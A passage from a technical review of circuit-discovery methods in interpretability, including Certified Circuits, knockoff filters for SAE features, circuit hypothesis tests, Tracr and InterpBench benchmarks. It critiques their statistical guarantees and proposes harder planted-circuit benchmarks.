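Certified Circuits deletes each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs any circuit search on what is left, and does this 1,000 times. A component goes in if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select it and out if more than $\tau$ reject it. Otherwise the method abstains, which also keeps the component out of the circuit. The guarantee covers up to

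$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or replacements of examples.

The formula follows from bounding the effect of $r$ edits. The edits make no difference in runs that delete all the edited examples, which happens with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$. Therefore, the share of runs that select a component can change by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^r$, and a share above $\tau$ stays above one half if $p_{\text{del}}^r\ge 1.5-\tau$.

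The paper's theorem states that every certified component keeps its status after the edits, but this argument shows only that the majority decision about each component stays the same. With the settings for images, $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$, the guarantee covers one edit. Replacing one image could lower the share of runs that select a component from 0.96 to 0.56. Most runs would still select it, but the method would abstain and the component would drop out of the circuit.

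The larger guarantees, for 42 to 59 edits, come from deleting 99 percent of 100 prompts, which leaves about one prompt per run on average. About 37 percent of runs would then keep no prompts. If those runs selected nothing, no edge could reach a share above 0.63, so the implementation must handle them in some other way. At this setting, an edge recurs only if the search picks it for almost any single prompt. That is a reasonable criterion, but it excludes components that only some templates use.

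In GPT-2 small, certified circuits for IOI matched EAP-IG's best accuracy with 12.9 percent of the edges instead of 30 percent. In an image classifier, they raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 83 to 95 percent with about half as many components. On deliberately difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94 percent accurate and the full network only 7 percent. Anani and colleagues present this as good generalization, but they tested each class's circuit only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get a perfect score on crocodiles. Circuits so much more accurate than the network also can't be faithful to it.

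### Knockoffs

Knockoffs handle correlated variables more directly, by giving every variable a decoy. The decoys have the same correlations with each other and with the other variables as the originals do, and the researcher constructs them without looking at the response $y$. More exactly, swapping any set of variables with their decoys must leave the joint distribution unchanged. One then fits a model to the originals and decoys together and computes

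$$W_j=|\hat b_j|-|\tilde b_j|,$$

where $\hat b_j$ is the coefficient of variable $j$ and $\tilde b_j$ that of its decoy. If $x_j$ adds nothing to the prediction of $y$ once the other variables are known, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of very negative values therefore estimates how many of the very positive ones are false. For a target of 10 percent, one selects every variable with $W_j\ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

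$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le 0.1 .$$

This handles $x_3$ correctly, because although the lasso may still give $x_3$ a coefficient, $x_3$'s decoy is just as likely to get the larger one. The method doesn't need the irrepresentable condition, because the decoys share the correlations that cause the lasso's errors.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to SAE features from one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled as positive or negative. Out of 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity and fitted an ℓ1-penalized logistic regression. With a target false discovery rate of 10 percent, the method selected 129 features. Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report that at most 10 percent of these are false, but the target limits the average share of false discoveries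 over repeated experiments, and the share in any single list can be higher.

The guarantee also depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a Gaussian distribution with the features' estimated covariance. One of the top features is active on only 5 percent of sentences and zero on the rest, while its Gaussian decoy is almost never exactly zero, so swapping the two would be easy to notice. The proof therefore no longer applies, though the coin-flip property may still hold approximately.

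A selected feature is one that helps predict the label given the other 511. If $x_1$ had been among the 32,256 features left out, $x_3$ would count as a true discovery, because it carries information about $x_1$ that nothing else in the data supplies. Conversely, if two features are exact copies, neither adds anything to the other, so both count as irrelevant however important they are. Enkhbayar's conclusion that 75 percent of the features carry no relevant signal therefore doesn't follow from the method's failure to select them.

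The label is also a human judgment about the review, and a feature can predict it even if Pythia never uses that feature. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance, but elsewhere calls the selected features genuine computational patterns.

Knockoffs would work much better with random ablations. The researcher draws the masks and so knows their distribution exactly, and a second, independent set of masks makes perfect decoys. If the response were the network's output, a true discovery would be a component whose removal affects that output under the chosen ablations.

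### Testing a proposed circuit

One can test a finished circuit instead of controlling errors during the search. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model outscore each other equally often, within a tolerance. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of what remains are statistically independent of the full model's scores, as they should be if nothing relevant is left. The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and records how much the score changes. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of score changes from removing useless edges. An edge in the circuit counts as unnecessary if the test rejects the hypothesis that removing it changes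 the score more than 90 percent of these random removals do.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two come from transformers compiled to run known programs, and both behave as an ideal circuit should. Researchers found the other four in trained models. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, passes the independence and minimality tests. The circuit for completing Python documentation passes only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small pass none of the three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's without much loss of faithfulness.

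Failing the equivalence test isn't always serious. The test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 5 higher on half the prompts and 5 lower on the rest passes. Passing can also be weak evidence, because in all three tests a circuit passes when the data don't reject the ideal hypothesis, which is easier with a small sample. Shi and colleagues say they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

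They also compare each circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90 percent of the model's edges. This shows that they are not arbitrary subgraphs, but any circuit found by searching for faithfulness should easily be more faithful than random ones. In all four cases, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. On IOI and Greater-Than, however, when the ablations used activity from altered prompts, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw the same pattern with IOI's heads. The damage from removing a circuit can therefore overstate how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for.

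## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows GPT-2's true mechanism, so researchers cannot check a proposed circuit against it. They have therefore built networks whose mechanism they chose in advance, and tested what the searches find in them.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, which has two kinds of instruction. One transforms each position separately, and the compiler turns it into an MLP block. The other selects some positions and averages a variable over them, and the compiler turns it into an attention head. The compiler arranges these blocks in layers so that each runs after the ones it depends on. It also gives each variable directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses.

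One program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the input "xacx", an MLP block marks the x's by writing 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages these marks over the tokens so far and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If we count whole heads, the circuit has four edges:

- from the input to the MLP block, which needs to know the token
- from the MLP block to the head, which averages the marks
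- from the input to the head, which needs positions to ignore later tokens
- from the head to the output.

The compiled model also has an attention layer before these parts and an MLP block after them. Both do nothing and are there only because attention and MLP layers have to alternate.

### Training a network to follow a program

Most weights and activations in a compiled transformer are exactly zero, very unlike those in a trained one. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train ordinary-looking transformers to follow a given program. They assign each step of the program to a component, then use pairs of inputs to enforce the assignment. For example, if the program runs on "xacx" but uses the marks from "aaax", it returns 0, 0, 0, 1/4. During training, they make the same swap in the MLP block assigned to compute the marks and penalize the network if its output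 differs.

This doesn't stop the other components from interfering, and they did interfere in networks trained this way. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activity of unassigned components and penalize any change in the output. InterpBench contains 86 networks trained with this added penalty, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Their weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks.

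### Scoring the edges

A two-layer transformer with four heads per layer has 54 possible edges between whole components. If the true mechanism uses four of them, a search that returns no edges still classifies about 93 percent of the 54 correctly, so accuracy is not a useful score. Counting the missed and added edges is better, though a search that returns no edges still makes only four errors.

Another common score is the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the share of true edges found against the share of false edges admitted as the cutoff loosens. It equals the chance that a random true edge ranks above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Even with a high AUC, many false edges can rank above the true ones, especially in a large graph. An AUC of 0.9 means that an average of 5 of the 50 false edges rank above each true edge. If 100 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges were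 true, an AUC of 0.99 would still put about 324 false edges above the average true one.

AUC also covers every cutoff, so it doesn't test whether a researcher could have picked a good one.

### What the searches recover

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports perfect recovery of two compiled programs, the one above and one that reverses a list. Both this result and ACDC's recovery of the same programs relied on zero ablation, which suits compiled networks because their idle parts output zero anyway.

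The two programs needed different sparsity targets, learning rates and numbers of steps (720 and 6,000). For the second program, it was easy to penalize too little or too much. Someone who knows the true circuit can see which has happened, but GPT-2's true circuit is unknown. On GPT-2, 12 runs of Edge Pruning with different seeds produced almost equally faithful circuits, yet pairs of these circuits typically overlapped by only 0.5 to 0.7.

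Gupta and colleagues compared the AUCs of several methods on 16 InterpBench networks. On a random task, ACDC scored higher than EAP about 91 percent of the time and higher than a mask over whole components 74 percent of the time. It beat EAP-IG and a mask over edges only 54 to 56 percent of the time. The benchmark may partly explain EAP's low scores, because EAP relies on a single gradient and these networks have very small gradients. The gradients are possibly small because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until they made no errors.

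Recovering a circuit exactly is much harder than ranking its edges well. In Yin and colleagues' error counts for the same 16 networks, 85 percent of the edges EAP-IG returned were true on average, but it found only 49 percent of the true edges. In 11 networks it returned no false edges and missed exactly one true edge. At least eight of the nine two-edge circuits seem to be a single component with one edge in and one out. EAP-IG returned one of the two edges each time, so the input had no path to the output. Any test of faithfulness would reject such a circuit, so I think the cutoff is more to blame here than the ranking.

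### Faithfulness as the score

Most newer comparisons use networks without a planted circuit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on four tasks (IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question) in four pretrained language models. For each method, it plots faithfulness against circuit size at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the graph. One score is the area under this curve, which is larger for circuits that do the task well. The other is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the model. Only a fifth model, trained by InterpBench's method to do IOI with a known circuit, makes it possible to compute an AUC against the true edges. *MIB* finds that attribution and mask methods locate circuits best.

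The scores on the four pretrained models can't show whether a method has missed a duplicate subcircuit. Suppose $C_1$ and $C_2$ each make up half of the OR network. A method that ranks all of $C_1$ first gives a perfectly faithful circuit once half the network is included. A method that alternates between the two may complete neither until nearly the whole network is included, and would then score much worse, although both subcircuits belong to the mechanism. Researchers now compete on these scores. For example, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) improves how a circuit is assembled from EAP-IG's scores, partly by using their signs.

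Other papers use a circuit found by hand as the right answer. By that standard, *IBCircuit* (2026) does better than competing methods on IOI but worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. The standard is doubtful, though. Gupta and colleagues found that swapping the activity of GPT-2's first MLP block changes the output on 99.9 percent of IOI prompts. The hand-found circuit leaves this block out because Wang and colleagues didn't study it. A method can also have high overlap with the hand-found circuit but low faithfulness. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), three attribution methods had overlaps of 0.43, 0.43 and 0.50 with the hand-found IOI heads. The method with the highest overlap had the lowest faithfulness under zero ablation, 0.22 compared with 0.70 and 0.88 for the other two.

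Planted circuits let researchers test the faithfulness measure itself. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made wrong circuits of equal size by swapping some parts of the planted circuits in ten InterpBench networks. They then checked whether a circuit ever scored higher on faithfulness than another that agreed more often with the full model on new prompts.

When the replacement was activity from other prompts, an edited circuit wrongly beat the planted one in 0 to 9 percent of pairs, depending on the task. These errors lowered agreement with the model by at most 0.34 percentage points on average. When the replacement was zeros, the rate of wrong wins reached 77 percent. On a task that swaps neighbouring numbers, the edited circuits that wrongly won agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the planted one.

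The contrast is less surprising given that Geng and colleagues always measure agreement by swapping in activity from other prompts, and InterpBench trains its networks with the same kind of swap. But matching the ablation to the training doesn't remove every error. On one task, the more faithful of two edited circuits was the worse one in 4.5 percent of pairs, by an average of 12 points. Among circuits that real searches found in pretrained models, this happened in 13 to 24 percent of pairs.

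### Why success may not carry over

The planted circuits in the 16 main InterpBench networks have only 2 to 8 edges, while Geng and colleagues need 963 edges to run the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2. Wainwright's formula roughly estimates that a lasso on random edge ablations would need about 36 runs to find 4 true edges among 54, and about 21,000 runs to find 963 among 32,491.

The signals are also unusually strong. Gupta and colleagues measured how often the output changes when one component gets its activity from another input.

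| Median share of outputs that change | Components in the circuit | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| InterpBench, fraction of x's | 100% | 0% |
| InterpBench, simplified IOI | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small, hand-found IOI circuit | 1.4% | 0.8% |

(The last row leaves out the first MLP block.) In the InterpBench networks, almost any cutoff separates the components inside the circuit from those outside it. No cutoff separates them in GPT-2, because some components outside the circuit matter more than some inside it.

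Redundancy is rare in these networks by design. Training requires the output to reflect every value swapped into an assigned component, which it couldn't do if a copy elsewhere kept supplying the old value. GPT-2's backup name movers, for example, would fail this requirement.

Components with no assigned role are truly inactive only in compiled networks. InterpBench penalizes an unassigned component if replacing its activity with its activity on another input changes the output, but the component can still contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes. In one network that tracks open and closed brackets, zeroing the median unassigned component changed 75 percent of outputs, while swapping its activity changed none. The planted circuit is therefore the correct answer for a search that swaps activity, but a search that zeroes components can return a different circuit without being wrong.

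### When a false edge is real

A trained network might also contain a second route that nobody planted. Training rules out the simplest kind, in which an unassigned head also computes the fraction of x's directly from the tokens, because the output then wouldn't fully follow a swap in the marks.

Training can miss a subtler kind of route, in which an assigned component passes its result to the next one through two unassigned components that duplicate each other. In the 16 main networks, training swapped unassigned components one at a time, and swapping either duplicate alone changes nothing, so training does not penalize the route. A search that found this route would be right, but the benchmark would count its edges as false.

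There is some evidence of joint effects like this. In a network that copies its input, replacing any one unassigned component with its mean changed at most 1 percent of outputs, but replacing all of them together changed 37 percent. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many components at once can push a network into unusual states, which could also explain the larger change. For most of the networks they added later, they replaced a random half of the unassigned components together to discourage backups.

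The labels can be wrong in simpler ways too. In the same copying network, swapping one of the planted components never changed the output, so a search that correctly leaves it out gets a lower score. Geng and colleagues found that the listed edges can omit contributions that the planted components make, so they kept every outgoing edge of those components instead, which gave circuits of 72 to 587 edges.

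### What a harder test would plant

A harder benchmark would include the cases that the theorems warn about, and the fraction program could be extended to cover them.

A correlated decoy would be a component that reads the same inputs as the true circuit but serves only a second task, like $x_3$ in the three-variable example. It has to be active on the test prompts to mislead a search method. Regressions on recorded activity would be the most likely to select it.

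To test duplicates, a network could have two heads that both compute the fraction and a later component that takes the larger value, as in an OR gate. The benchmark would need one score for finding a working route and another for finding both.

Weak contributors could add 0.5, 0.1 or 0.02 times the fraction of some other letter to the output. This would show the smallest effect each search detects before it starts including false edges, which is the minimum-signal condition in practice.

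Neither InterpBench nor MIB is designed to include any of these three difficulties, though some smaller experiments partly address them. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* planted redundancy in a toy model, and Bayat Makou and colleagues planted two separate rules. InterpBench's training method can also make several known circuits share one MLP block, which is closer to how a language model uses its parts. A benchmark with all three difficulties in one network, at known strengths, would give much better evidence about whether a search that works on planted circuits is likely to work on GPT-2.
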